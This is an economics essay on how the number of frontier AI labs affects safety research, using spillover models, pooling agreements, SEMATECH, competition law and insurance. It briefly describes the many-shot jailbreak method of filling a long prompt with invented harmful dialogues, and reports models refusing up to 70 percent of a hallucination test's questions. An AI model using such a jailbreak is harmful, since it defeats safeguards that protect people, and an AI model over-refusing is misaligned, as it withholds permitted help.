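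The standard model of two competing firms comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Each firm first chooses its research and then its output. Research that lowers a firm's own unit cost by x also lowers its rival's by βx. It costs γx²/2, so halving a firm's unit cost reduction saves three quarters of the money. If the firms don't cooperate, each chooses

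x = (a − A)(2 − β)/(4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

where a is the highest price any customer would pay, A is the unit cost before research, and b is the rate at which the price falls as the firms sell more.

The factor 2 − β reflects competition for customers. A firm's sales respond to its own research in proportion to 2 − β, because the part that leaks strengthens its rival. They respond to the rival's research in proportion to 2β − 1. When β is below 0.5, this is negative, so a firm loses sales when its rival does more research. When β is above 0.5, the firm gains more sales from what it learns than it loses to the stronger rival.

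With a − A at 100 and bγ at 4, the formulas give these amounts:

| Spillover rate β | Research by each firm | Usable by each firm | Best research by each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 26.1 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 50 |

The last column shows the amount of research that would be best for firms and customers together if the firms also sold the best quantity. This amount rises with β because each finding helps both firms, but the amount the firms actually choose falls.

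De Bondt, Slaets and Cassiman (1992), in *The degree of spillovers and the number of rivals for maximum effective R&D*, extended the analysis to more rivals. With n firms, the formula becomes

x = 2(a − A)(n − β(n − 1))/(bγ(n + 1)² − 2(n − β(n − 1))(1 + β(n − 1)))

With the same numbers as before, the total research of all firms is:

| Spillover rate β | One firm | Two firms | Five firms | Ten firms |
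|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 25.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| 0.75 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 4.3 |

Total research therefore rises with the number of firms when little leaks and falls when nearly everything leaks. At β = 0.5, the total grows in the same proportions as in the example with harmless leaks, and each firm's usable knowledge stays at 14.3 however many firms there are. At β = 0 and β = 1, each firm's usable knowledge falls to 7.5 with five firms and 4.3 with ten.

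These totals measure results, which can rise while spending falls. At β = 0.5, five firms produce two thirds more than one firm but spend 44 percent less, because small research programmes cost less per unit of results in this model.

Stepanova (2009), in *R&D Spillovers, Concentration and Market Performance*, reports that De Bondt and colleagues found usable research to be highest at β = 0.5, where β is the share of each firm's results that leaks to each rival. She explains that this may be an artefact of the model. If n firms divide one budget equally, each gets 1/√n of the result that a single firm would have got. With leaks, each can use (1 + β(n − 1))/√n of that result, which is more than the whole of it if β exceeds (√n − 1)/(n − 1). For five firms that threshold is 0.31, and above it each of them can use more research than a single firm with the whole budget. The economist Rabah Amir,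 whom Stepanova cites, considers the model questionable in that range.

Stepanova therefore uses a different model, in which firms' spending spills over rather than their results. Receiving spillovers worth $1 million puts a firm in the same position as spending another $1 million itself, so it has already used up the cheap improvements. Here each firm's usable cost reduction always falls as firms enter. With the numbers above and β at 0.5, it is 14.3 for one firm, 9.1 for two and 4.3 for five.

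Which model better fits AI safety depends on what the labs work on. If they all try the obvious experiments first, a rival's results add little to what a lab already has, and Stepanova's model fits better. If they specialise, the older model is more plausible than it seems. Stepanova also finds that profit per firm is highest when β is between 0.56 and 0.74. Firms as a group would therefore prefer quite a lot of leakage, as would the five labs in the example, although each would rather its own results didn't leak.

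All of this concerns research that firms do to beat one another. The case for an absolute fall is much weaker for research on preventing catastrophes, because one firm's benefit from it hardly reduces another's.

### Learning from others takes research of one's own

In these models, a lab with no safety researchers can use as much of its rivals' work as a lab with a hundred. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, instead assume that firms do research partly to improve their ability to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Cohen and Levinthal call this ability absorptive capacity. A firm that wants to benefit from spillovers then has a reason to do more research, and they show that spillovers within an industry may increase its total research, contrary to the traditional result.

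To include this in the first example, suppose that a lab doing x units of research can use a fraction x/(x + 50) of what the others find. A lab that does no research can use none of it, and one that does 50 units can use half. Leaks are harmless again, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Labs | Total spending | Fraction each lab can use | Usable by each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 |
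| 2 | 154 | 0.61 | 124 |
| 3 | 207 | 0.58 | 149 |
| 5 | 310 | 0.55 | 199 |

Usable knowledge now rises when labs enter, because each new lab gives the others more to learn and so more reason to do the research that lets them learn it. If the five labs could use 55 percent of one another's findings without doing any research, they would spend only 156 in total. Because they need to do research to use those findings, they spend more than that, but still less than the 500 that five completely secretive labs would spend. In this example, the wish to learn only partly offsets free riding.

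When research findings leak to competitors, firms have less reason to produce them, but more reason to do research that helps them absorb what others leak. Cohen and Levinthal conclude in *Absorptive Capacity* that the incentive to absorb may in some cases be stronger than the disincentive from leaks. They combined surveys of firms with US Federal Trade Commission data on the sales and research spending of their business units, and found that more leakage was associated with more research in two groups of industries. They don't regard this as a direct test of their model.

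Something similar probably holds for AI safety. Anyone can read a paper on interpretability, but applying it to a new model takes people who understand the method and can run experiments on that model. The training method that worked on a small model made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which shows why a lab can't simply copy what it reads. A new lab without a safety team would therefore get little from published research, however much there was.

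AI agents could weaken this link, because a lab that rents them needs fewer specialists to use other labs' findings. The labs with the smallest safety teams would then be able to use more findings, which would be good for safety, but the other labs would lose one of their reasons to do research.

### Evidence from other firms

These effects are hard to measure because firms that could learn from each other often compete for the same customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2004), in *Identifying technological spillovers and product market rivalry*, proposed to separate learning from competition by using one measure of how close US firms are in technology and another of how close they are in the products they sell. Intel and IBM, for example, worked on similar technologies but sold mostly different products, whereas IBM and Apple both sold personal computers. If Intel's research helps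 IBM while Apple's hurts it, the difference appears in measures such as market value and patents.

"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) uses data on US firms from 1981 to 2001. A firm's market value and productivity rose when firms working on similar technology did more research, and its market value fell when its product rivals did more. To check that research was the cause, the paper uses changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. The gain from other firms' knowledge was larger than the loss of sales to rivals. The paper estimates a return on research of about 55 percent for society and 21 percent for the firm that paid for it, so the firm received well under half of the benefit.

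In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 and found that spillovers were about as large as in the 1980s. They estimated that social returns were roughly four times private returns.

These results are good evidence that firms do less research than would be best for everyone, but they don't show that adding a firm reduces total research. They are averages over many industries, and most pairs of firms in the data don't compete. Frontier AI labs use similar technology and sell similar products to the same customers, so a finding that leaks from one lab to another is likely to help the lab that receives it and hurt the lab that produced it more than usual.

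Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, study a decision closer to the one AI labs face. They collected about 800,000 scientific publications by companies from 1980 to 2015 and looked at which patents cited them. A citation in a firm's own patent suggests that the firm used the research, and a citation in a competitor's patent suggests that the competitor did. Firms produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it.

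This matches the example with costly leaks. But patent citations miss much of what firms learn from one another, and software companies often rely on secrecy or speed instead of patents. The study also covers science in general rather than safety research in particular. A chemical company gains nothing when a rival's products improve, but an AI lab might well gain if a rival's model became less dangerous.

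### Safety work that customers pay for

Labs also sell access to their models, so they can recover part of the cost of safety work from the firms that build on those models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that buy access to it. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the supplier's doesn't.

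The supplier first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each customer over a fee for access. Each customer can add safety training of its own before it competes with the others. The supplier's training helps every customer, so the return on it grows with the number of customers. But the supplier gets only a fraction φ of that gain, which depends on its bargaining power, so it does too little safety training.

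As long as the customers also do some safety training, and pay a subscription that covers the cost of running the model plus a fixed fee, the amount of safety data the supplier collects is

(m·φ·ρ·r)^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here m is the number of customers and r is the cost of a customer's data point divided by the cost of a supplier's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the supplier's data carries over to the customers' tasks. The same formula without φ gives the amount of data that would maximise the combined profit of supplier and customers. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the supplier collects a quarter of that amount. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more data, but they don't reach such a deal because they negotiate separately.

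In this range, more work by the supplier saves money but doesn't make the final products safer, because the customers cut their own training by just enough to offset it. Products become safer only when the supplier does so much that the customers stop their own training entirely, which can happen if there are enough customers.

Tsoy suggests that more suppliers would lower fees without changing how much each one invests, if switching is difficult. (If customers could switch freely, suppliers would compete away their profits and leave the market.) This seems right only if each supplier keeps the same number of customers. Suppose 12 firms buy from one supplier, r is 20, and φ and ρ are 0.5. The formula gives 3,600 data points. If a second supplier takes half of the customers, each supplier has 6 and collects 900 data points, so together they collect 1,800, half as many as before. New customers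 or an agreement to share the data would offset this.

The model covers lesser harms such as toxicity and bad advice but leaves out catastrophic risks. This seriously limits its relevance here, because a travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it but has no reason to pay extra to make a worldwide catastrophe slightly less likely.

An insurer that had to pay for the damage AI causes might have a reason to fund safety research that helps every lab. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, blames the shortage of safety research on spillovers and high upfront costs. He notes that insurers sometimes do such research and share it with the firms they insure. He would like a single specialised insurer to cover the major AI developers for catastrophes. That insurer would benefit from a finding at every lab it covered, so it would have no reason to mind if the finding leaked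 between them.

### Why labs publish and why they withhold

Labs do publish safety research, so publishing must have advantages for them too, including in hiring. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers, and found that employers who let their scientists publish offered lower salaries. Comparing offers to the same person matters because better scientists might get both more freedom and higher pay, which would hide the tradeoff in a comparison between scientists. AI researchers presumably value publication as well, particularly those who may want to return to a university.

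A good paper also improves a lab's reputation with customers and governments, and it may set a standard. If regulators adopt a test that one lab designed, that lab already knows how to pass it, while its competitors have to catch up.

Some labs also want their rivals to be safer. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes a way to get around a model's safeguards by filling a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The method worked on several companies' models. Anthropic told other developers about it in confidence before publishing, and said it wanted the problem fixed. Sales alone don't easily explain this, since Anthropic could have fixed its own models and left the others exposed. But concern for the industry's reputation would also explain it, because a scandal at one lab might hurt them all.

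Publishing also has disadvantages. A published method may improve competitors' products, and a published attack may help people who want to misuse AI. Researchers also have to write the paper, remove confidential details and get approval, which takes time they could spend on the next experiment.

The number of labs affects some of these considerations and not others. Suppose that publishing a finding brings a lab g in hiring and reputation and costs k in time. For each rival that uses the finding, the lab gains t because the rival's model is safer and loses l because the rival's product is better. It publishes if

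g − k + (n − 1)(t − l) > 0

Whether adding labs encourages or discourages publication depends on whether a lab would rather its typical rival knew the finding. If g is 3, k is 1, t is 0.5 and l is 1, a lab publishes when there are four labs, is indifferent when there are five, and withholds the finding when there are six. If t is 1.5 instead, each additional lab makes publication more attractive.

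The loss to rivals probably grows more slowly with each added competitor, though. Once two or three competitors offer the same improvement, it no longer attracts many customers, and another competitor makes little difference. If the total loss in the example were capped at 2.4, the lab would publish with six labs after all, since its gains would be 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5. A new lab should then discourage publication most when few labs exist.

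A lab can also warn its competitors privately, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum do, instead of publishing a finding openly or keeping it secret.

### Publication rules

Labs' official policies have distinguished safety research from capability research for years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, but to share more research on safety, policy and standards. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish work that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress.

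These policies leave room for commercial secrecy. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at that point. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason was decisive, since withholding the same information serves both.

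Google DeepMind had long published more freely than most companies. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than its competitors. Another paper, about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, reportedly didn't appear because it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

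The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the embargo seems to have targeted commercially useful work more than safety research. But if the accounts are right, the two blocked papers were at least partly about safety. Neither contained a method a rival could have used to improve its product, which suggests that fear of embarrassment can keep research private as effectively as competition can.

An embargo also lowers β, but paper counts don't capture this because the paper is still published. If a finding is useful for a year before something better replaces it, a six-month delay halves its value to other labs.

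As far as is publicly known, no lab's publication rule depends on the number of competitors. The timing of the changes to these rules fits increasing competition, but models also became more dangerous and much more profitable over the same years, and either development could have made labs more secretive even if no new ones had entered.

### Safety methods that also raise capability

The distinction between safety and capability research is hardest to apply to methods that help with both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential early version in 2017, as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang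 et al., 2022) then applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The method made models less toxic and somewhat more truthful, and it also made ChatGPT possible. Every major lab adopted it. By publishing it, OpenAI let competitors use a method behind its most successful product, so a lab that discovered something comparable today might hesitate to publish it.

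Safety training doesn't always bring a lab this kind of benefit, and its effect can depend on the size of the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic, found that the training made small models worse at many standard tasks but didn't harm large ones, and improved some of their results.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how far safety tests simply measure capability. They gave dozens of models standard capability tests, combined each model's results into one score, and compared it with the model's scores on safety tests. Many of the safety scores were strongly correlated with capability. On a common test of truthfulness, for instance, more capable models did better without any special safety work. Other tests were largely independent of capability, and on tests of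 dangerous knowledge more capable models did worse, because they knew more.

This gives a rough idea of which research a lab could share without much helping its rivals compete. A method that removes dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't make a rival's product more attractive, but a method that makes answers more accurate does. However, the study compared different models and didn't test the effects of particular methods. Two scores can rise together across models even if a method that improves one doesn't improve the other.

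Even research that seems far from any product can turn out to be useful for building one. In 2022 Anthropic published work on "induction heads", small mechanisms inside language models that continue patterns seen earlier in a text. Later that year Fu, Dao and colleagues, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used a test based on induction heads to design a new type of language model that was faster on long texts. The researchers were academics and did nothing wrong, and their design hasn't replaced the usual one. A cautious lab could still cite the case as a reason to withhold interpretability research. But nobody can rule out such uses in advance, so the same argument would apply to almost any finding. Labs that prefer secrecy for commercial reasons could easily make it too.

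## Agreements to pool safety research as the number of labs grows

Labs that set their research budgets together would consider the benefit to all of them. In the earlier example with harmless leaks, this triples the research each of the five labs can use. The possible gain from such an agreement grows with the number of labs, but a larger group may find the agreement harder to keep.

### What changes when labs decide together

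Firms that compete for customers don't always do more research when they cooperate. In the two-firm model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, one firm's research helps the other on balance only if the spillover rate β is above one half. Firms that choose their research together therefore agree to do more above that rate and less below it. Each firm's research becomes

x = (a − A)(1 + β)/(4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

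The symbols mean the same as before. The only change from the formula for separate decisions is that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, and these expressions are equal when β is one half.

The threshold is the same for any number of firms if the model is extended as before, because one firm's research still affects each rival's sales in proportion to 2β − 1. With K = 1 + β(n − 1), each of n cooperating firms does

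x = 2(a − A)K/(bγ(n + 1)² − 2K²)

With a − A at 100 and bγ at 4, as before, the firms' total research is:

| Spillover rate β | How firms choose | Two firms | Five firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separately | 25.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 |
| 0 | Together | 11.8 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | Either way | 19.0 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| 1 | Separately | 12.5 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | Together | 28.6 | 53.2 | 70.4 |

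When all research spills over to other firms, adding firms reduces total research if they set their research levels separately and raises it if they set them jointly. When no research spills over, both effects are reversed.

The low totals for cooperating firms at β = 0 come entirely from competition for customers. If a lab loses nothing when its rivals learn to prevent a catastrophe, an agreement raises research at any spillover rate above zero.

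An agreement can also change the spillover rate, β. In a correction to their article *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that findings spread more among members of an agreement, and that β can reach 1 if the members merge their laboratories.

Sharing more findings can slow progress if firms don't also agree on how much research to do. In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) found that a joint venture whose members still choose their research competitively makes less technical progress than firms working independently, and leads to higher prices. Such an agreement gets worse with every new member. In the example above, if firms start with β at 0.5 and then share everything but still choose separately, what each can use falls from 14.3 units to 12.5 with two firms and to 4.3 with ten.

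This result is also less severe for research that doesn't affect competition. In the example with harmless leaks, when labs share everything, each can still use 100 units but together they spend only 100, so they save money without learning more.

Labs could form several research ventures instead of one. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, show that splitting an industry-wide venture into competing ones sometimes lowers prices, and that when it does, two ventures are best. Two rival groups of labs would presumably repeat some of each other's safety research, but they could also check each other's results.

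### Whether more members make an agreement harder to keep

In an invented example, n labs decide every year whether to contribute one unit of research. Each unit takes 1 from the payoff of the lab that does it and adds m to every lab's payoff, including that lab's. Since m is less than 1, no lab would contribute if there were only one year. But nm is more than 1, so all the labs gain if all contribute. They agree to contribute every year, and to stop for good if any lab fails to.

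Let δ be the weight a lab gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A lab that keeps the agreement gets nm − 1 every year, which is worth (nm − 1)/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that breaks it gets (n − 1)m once and nothing afterwards. It therefore keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m)

| Labs | Lowest δ if each lab gets 0.5 per unit | Lowest δ if the labs divide a return of 1.5 per unit |
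|---|---|---|
| 2 | No gain from an agreement | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

When research is non-rival, adding members makes the agreement easier to keep, because each lab has more contributions from the others to lose. Adding members makes it harder to keep if the labs divide a fixed return, although even a very large group could keep it with a δ of 0.67.

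The weight δ also depends on how likely the agreement is to last until next year. If a lab would normally use 0.95 but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that someone will win the race before then, which would end the agreement, its δ falls to 0.57. That is enough to sustain an agreement among three labs that divide the return, but not among five. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, which gives them less reason to cooperate.

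The example also assumes that the labs would carry out their threat to stop cooperating if one leaves. Suppose six labs cooperate with m at 0.5, so that each gains 2 a year. If one leaves and the other five continue, the five still gain 1.5 each, while the one that left gains 2.5 without contributing. Stopping would hurt the five, so the sixth lab may not believe that they would do it. The same is true with five members and with four. With three, the two remaining labs would gain nothing by continuing, so the threat is believable. Without some other penalty, an agreement might therefore shrink to three members however many labs there are.

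Another objection is that breaches are harder to see in a large group. This matters for safety research, since labs won't even publish the size of their safety teams. But in the non-rival case, detection would have to become quite poor to cancel the advantage of having more labs. An agreement among ten labs with a one in eight chance of noticing a breach would be as hard to keep as one among three labs that notice every breach.

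Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, study a case where poor detection matters more. Each member can contribute only in some periods, and one contribution is enough for everyone. Members see whether anyone contributed but not who was able to. After a period without a contribution, all members stop contributing for a while and then start again.

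Warnings about new jailbreaks roughly fit Wang and Zudenkova's model. Suppose a new jailbreak appears every month, and each lab has a 20 percent chance of discovering it. Sharing a warning lowers a lab's payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of every lab that hasn't discovered the jailbreak by 5. If a month passes without a warning, the labs stop sharing for good. Two labs can't sustain this agreement at any discount factor δ. Three can if δ is at least 0.78, five or six need only 0.64, ten need 0.75, and twenty need 0.96.

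In the example, each new member makes the agreement more valuable up to about five labs, because someone is more likely to have a warning when a lab needs one. Beyond that, a lab that keeps quiet is increasingly likely to go unnoticed because another lab speaks up. Wang and Zudenkova find this pattern when the burden of contributing is moderate. If the burden is small enough, every additional member makes cooperation harder, and if it is too large, no group can cooperate. The best size in the example depends on invented numbers, so it isn't a recommendation to have five labs.

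(Stopping for good is a harsh rule. With five labs, there is a 33 percent chance each month that nobody has discovered the jailbreak, so the agreement would soon collapse by bad luck. Wang and Zudenkova recommend the shortest punishment that still keeps members honest.)

In this model, a lab contributes only because it will sometimes need the others. A lab so far ahead that it discovered every jailbreak itself would have no reason to take part, even though the others would want it as a member more than any other lab.

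### Trust between labs

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: a company expects the others to cooperate, gains a lot if everyone does, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by exploiting the others, and loses a lot if nobody cooperates. They leave open how the number of developers affects these conditions.

More labs could easily reduce trust. In an invented example, a lab gets 4 if every lab cooperates, −3 if it cooperates and another lab doesn't, 3 if it is the only lab that doesn't cooperate, and 0 if it and at least one other lab don't. It should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a 75 percent chance that all the others will. If the labs choose independently, it has to be 93 percent sure of each one when there are four others, and 97 percent sure when there are ten. The example applies to agreements that fail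 if a single member breaks them, such as a promise not to release a model before testing it. Pooling research depends less on every lab cooperating, because the other labs' findings are still useful when one lab contributes nothing.

Askell and colleagues suggest joint research partly as a way to build trust, since researchers who work together learn what each other's companies are doing. They also suggest increasing openness in small steps, so that no company can gain much by betraying the others at any one step. They acknowledge that companies find it hard to separate research ideas and code from their product plans.

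### SEMATECH

The closest large precedent is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 US chip makers formed in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the US government paid almost half. Each member contributed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million. Members also sent about 220 of the consortium's 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each.

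Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether SEMATECH made its members do more research or let them save money by sharing it. They compared research spending at 71 chip firms, including 6 of the 14 members, from 1970 to 1993. Membership reduced spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales, relative to other firms. They estimate the saving at about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of what the firms in their sample would otherwise have spent.

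The members may have learned just as much while spending less. Suppose 14 firms would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine. If the consortium tests it once for $10 million and shares the result with all of them, total spending falls by $130 million. Irwin and Klenow interpret the fall this way, but productivity varied too much for their estimates to confirm it.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, argue that the fall in spending doesn't settle the question. Firms that jointly commit to an amount of research may also choose to do less than before, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when little of each firm's research leaks to its rivals. Cheaper research could also attract new firms, whose spending would offset part of the fall.

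Flamm and Wang also show that sharing can increase spending. Suppose two firms must each spend $60 million on preliminary work and $50 million on their own product, which would earn $100 million. Neither firm starts alone, because it would lose $10 million. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $80 million and both go ahead, so total research spending rises from zero to $160 million. Safety research may often work like this, since many different experiments need the same expensive test environments.

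SEMATECH's members seem to have found it worthwhile. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million in return for about $17 million a year. When the government stopped paying in 1996, the remaining members contributed more than before. But three members had left by early 1993, complaining that the consortium now gave too much money to equipment makers, and some smaller firms said they couldn't afford to join.

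SEMATECH suggests that 14 competitors, more than the current number of frontier AI labs, can run a research programme together. But its members had a common foreign rival and a large subsidy. They also paid a percentage of their sales, which is much easier to check than the effort a lab puts into safety.

### What AI labs pool

AI labs have pooled much less money than the chip makers did. The main organisation for cooperation between them is the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the eleven main labs named in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* are not on this list, including xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese labs.

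The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays for research by independent scientists. It started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from the Forum's four founding members and several philanthropists. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, $10 million would pay 33 people for a year, compared with the 373 safety staff in Glass.ai's count.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a similar fund, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which helped raise the total to about £27 million. This is still small compared with SEMATECH's $200 million a year.

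The Forum's members also share warnings under their agreement of March 2025, though Felstead notes that they have published very few details. As far as is publicly known, the agreement doesn't commit any member to a set amount of research. It therefore resembles joint ventures in which firms share results but each chooses its own spending. Warnings about jailbreaks probably give customers little reason to switch labs, so the agreement is unlikely to do the damage that Kamien and colleagues' model predicts, but it may not add much research either.

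In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of hallucination, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with harmful requests. Felstead argues for such exchanges because they can reveal a lab's blind spots about its own models.

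Mutual testing takes much more work as labs are added. If every lab tests every other, two labs need 2 evaluations, five need 20, six need 30 and eleven need 110. An independent organisation could test each lab once, but it would need the labs' trust and access to their models.

Researchers from different labs also write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations. It argues that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that AI models write before they answer, and recommends that developers not train models in ways that make this reasoning less informative. Joint papers like this cost the labs little, so they are better evidence that researchers are willing to cooperate than that their employers are willing to fund it.

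Felstead thinks direct agreements between labs could go further than the Forum. Labs could share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller labs most, or build models together for testing. A new lab that couldn't afford its own frontier model might then contribute findings it could not have produced alone.

### Competition law

Competition law limits what labs can agree on. Felstead says the main concerns include agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide up markets, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. A joint test suite seems fairly unlikely to raise these concerns, but a promise to delay new models is an agreement to restrict output, even if its purpose is safety.

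Regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of joint research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that cooperate on research do even more of it if they also agree on how much to sell. With the earlier numbers and β at 1, each firm does 16.7 units of research instead of 14.3, but together they sell 22 percent less, so customers pay more. There is also some evidence that real firms use joint research as a cover for collusion. Sovinsky studied a policy change that made collusion less attractive, and found that afterward computer and semiconductor makers were 41 percent less likely to join research joint ventures, telecommunications firms 34 percent, and oil refiners 33 percent. If the firms had joined only for the research, the change should have made little difference.

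US law makes some room for joint research. A 1984 act gave registered research consortia a partial exemption, and SEMATECH was formed after it. The two US competition agencies also had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 to 2024. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. Felstead argues that uncertainty may deter labs from cooperating even where cooperation would be legal, and proposes new legislation or official guidance to protect responsible collaboration.

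The number of labs also affects the risk of collusion. If two of eleven labs run a joint project and begin to collude, customers can still go to the other nine. An agreement among all eleven would leave no outside labs to free ride, but customers would have no alternative if the labs colluded. Regulators may therefore be most concerned about the agreements that could add the most to shared research.

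### Requiring labs to pool through insurance

A government could stop labs from leaving by making membership compulsory. Trout doubts that the specialised insurer he favours would arise by itself, so he proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophes. The rules would encourage developers to form such an insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The rules would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a single company sets up to cover only itself. Developers would have to buy insurance, but the insurer would decide whether to do joint research.

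In the example at the start, a project costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each lab, so no lab pays for it. Suppose the $4 million is a reduction in the claims that an insurer expects from each lab. An insurer that covers two labs would save $8 million and wouldn't fund the project. With three labs it would save $12 million, which is more than the project costs, and with six it would save $24 million. Another lab therefore makes the research more likely, as long as the same insurer covers that lab too. If six labs bought cover from three insurers with two customers each, none of the insurers would fund the project alone.

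But the insurer counts only the losses it would have to pay for. If a policy covers at most $1 billion, research that prevents a $100 billion disaster saves the insurer no more than research that prevents a $1 billion one. Insurance may also make labs less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout accepts that this happens but argues that an insurer can offset it by inspecting labs and charging the riskier ones more. A national insurance requirement would also miss foreign labs unless it applied to everyone who sold AI services in the country.

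## Experiments and industry data on group size outside AI

The models described so far make different predictions about larger groups, depending on what they assume about the members. Economists have tested some of these predictions on paid volunteers, who can either contribute to a common fund or leave that to others. Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer, because real groups seldom change size without something else changing too.

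### The token experiment

In the standard experiment, each person gets some tokens and divides them between a private account and a common fund. A token in the private account pays its owner 1 cent. A token in the fund pays m cents to every member of the group, including the person who put it there. As in the yearly agreement among labs described earlier, m is less than 1 and nm is more than 1, so each person earns most by keeping every token, but the group earns most if all of them go into the fund. For the $10 million project that was worth $4 million to each lab, m would be 0.4. The experiment usually ends after ten rounds.

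When a group grows, m can stay the same or fall. If m stays at 0.3 as the group grows from four people to ten, the original members lose nothing, so rivalry in use is 0, and a token's value to the whole group rises from 1.2 to 3 cents. If a token's value to the group stays at 3 cents, m falls from 0.75 to 0.3, and rivalry in use is 1. Someone who compared only four people at 0.75 with ten people at 0.3 couldn't tell whether the ten gave less because there were more of them or because each got a smaller return.

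Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied group size and the return each member received per token separately. At a return of 0.3, groups of four put 13 percent of their tokens in the fund and groups of ten put in 29 percent. At 0.75, the figures were 50 and 46 percent. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, calculated these averages from the original data and found that only the first difference was statistically significant. So larger groups did not contribute significantly less when the return stayed the same. But contributions fell from 50 percent in groups of four at 0.75 to 29 percent in groups of ten at 0.3, the decline Olson expected when members have to divide the benefit.

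*Dilemma of Dilemmas* mentions that Isaac and Walker adjusted the number of tokens each person got in this experiment to keep the earnings from full cooperation similar across group sizes. At a given return, ten people therefore had about as many tokens in total as four did. Going from four people to ten, the total in the fund thus more than doubled at the low return and fell by about 8 percent at the high one. In the earlier fixed-pool example, the total halved between five labs and ten, so total contributions held up much better among these volunteers than among the model's labs when more participants shared the pool.

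### Groups of up to 100 people

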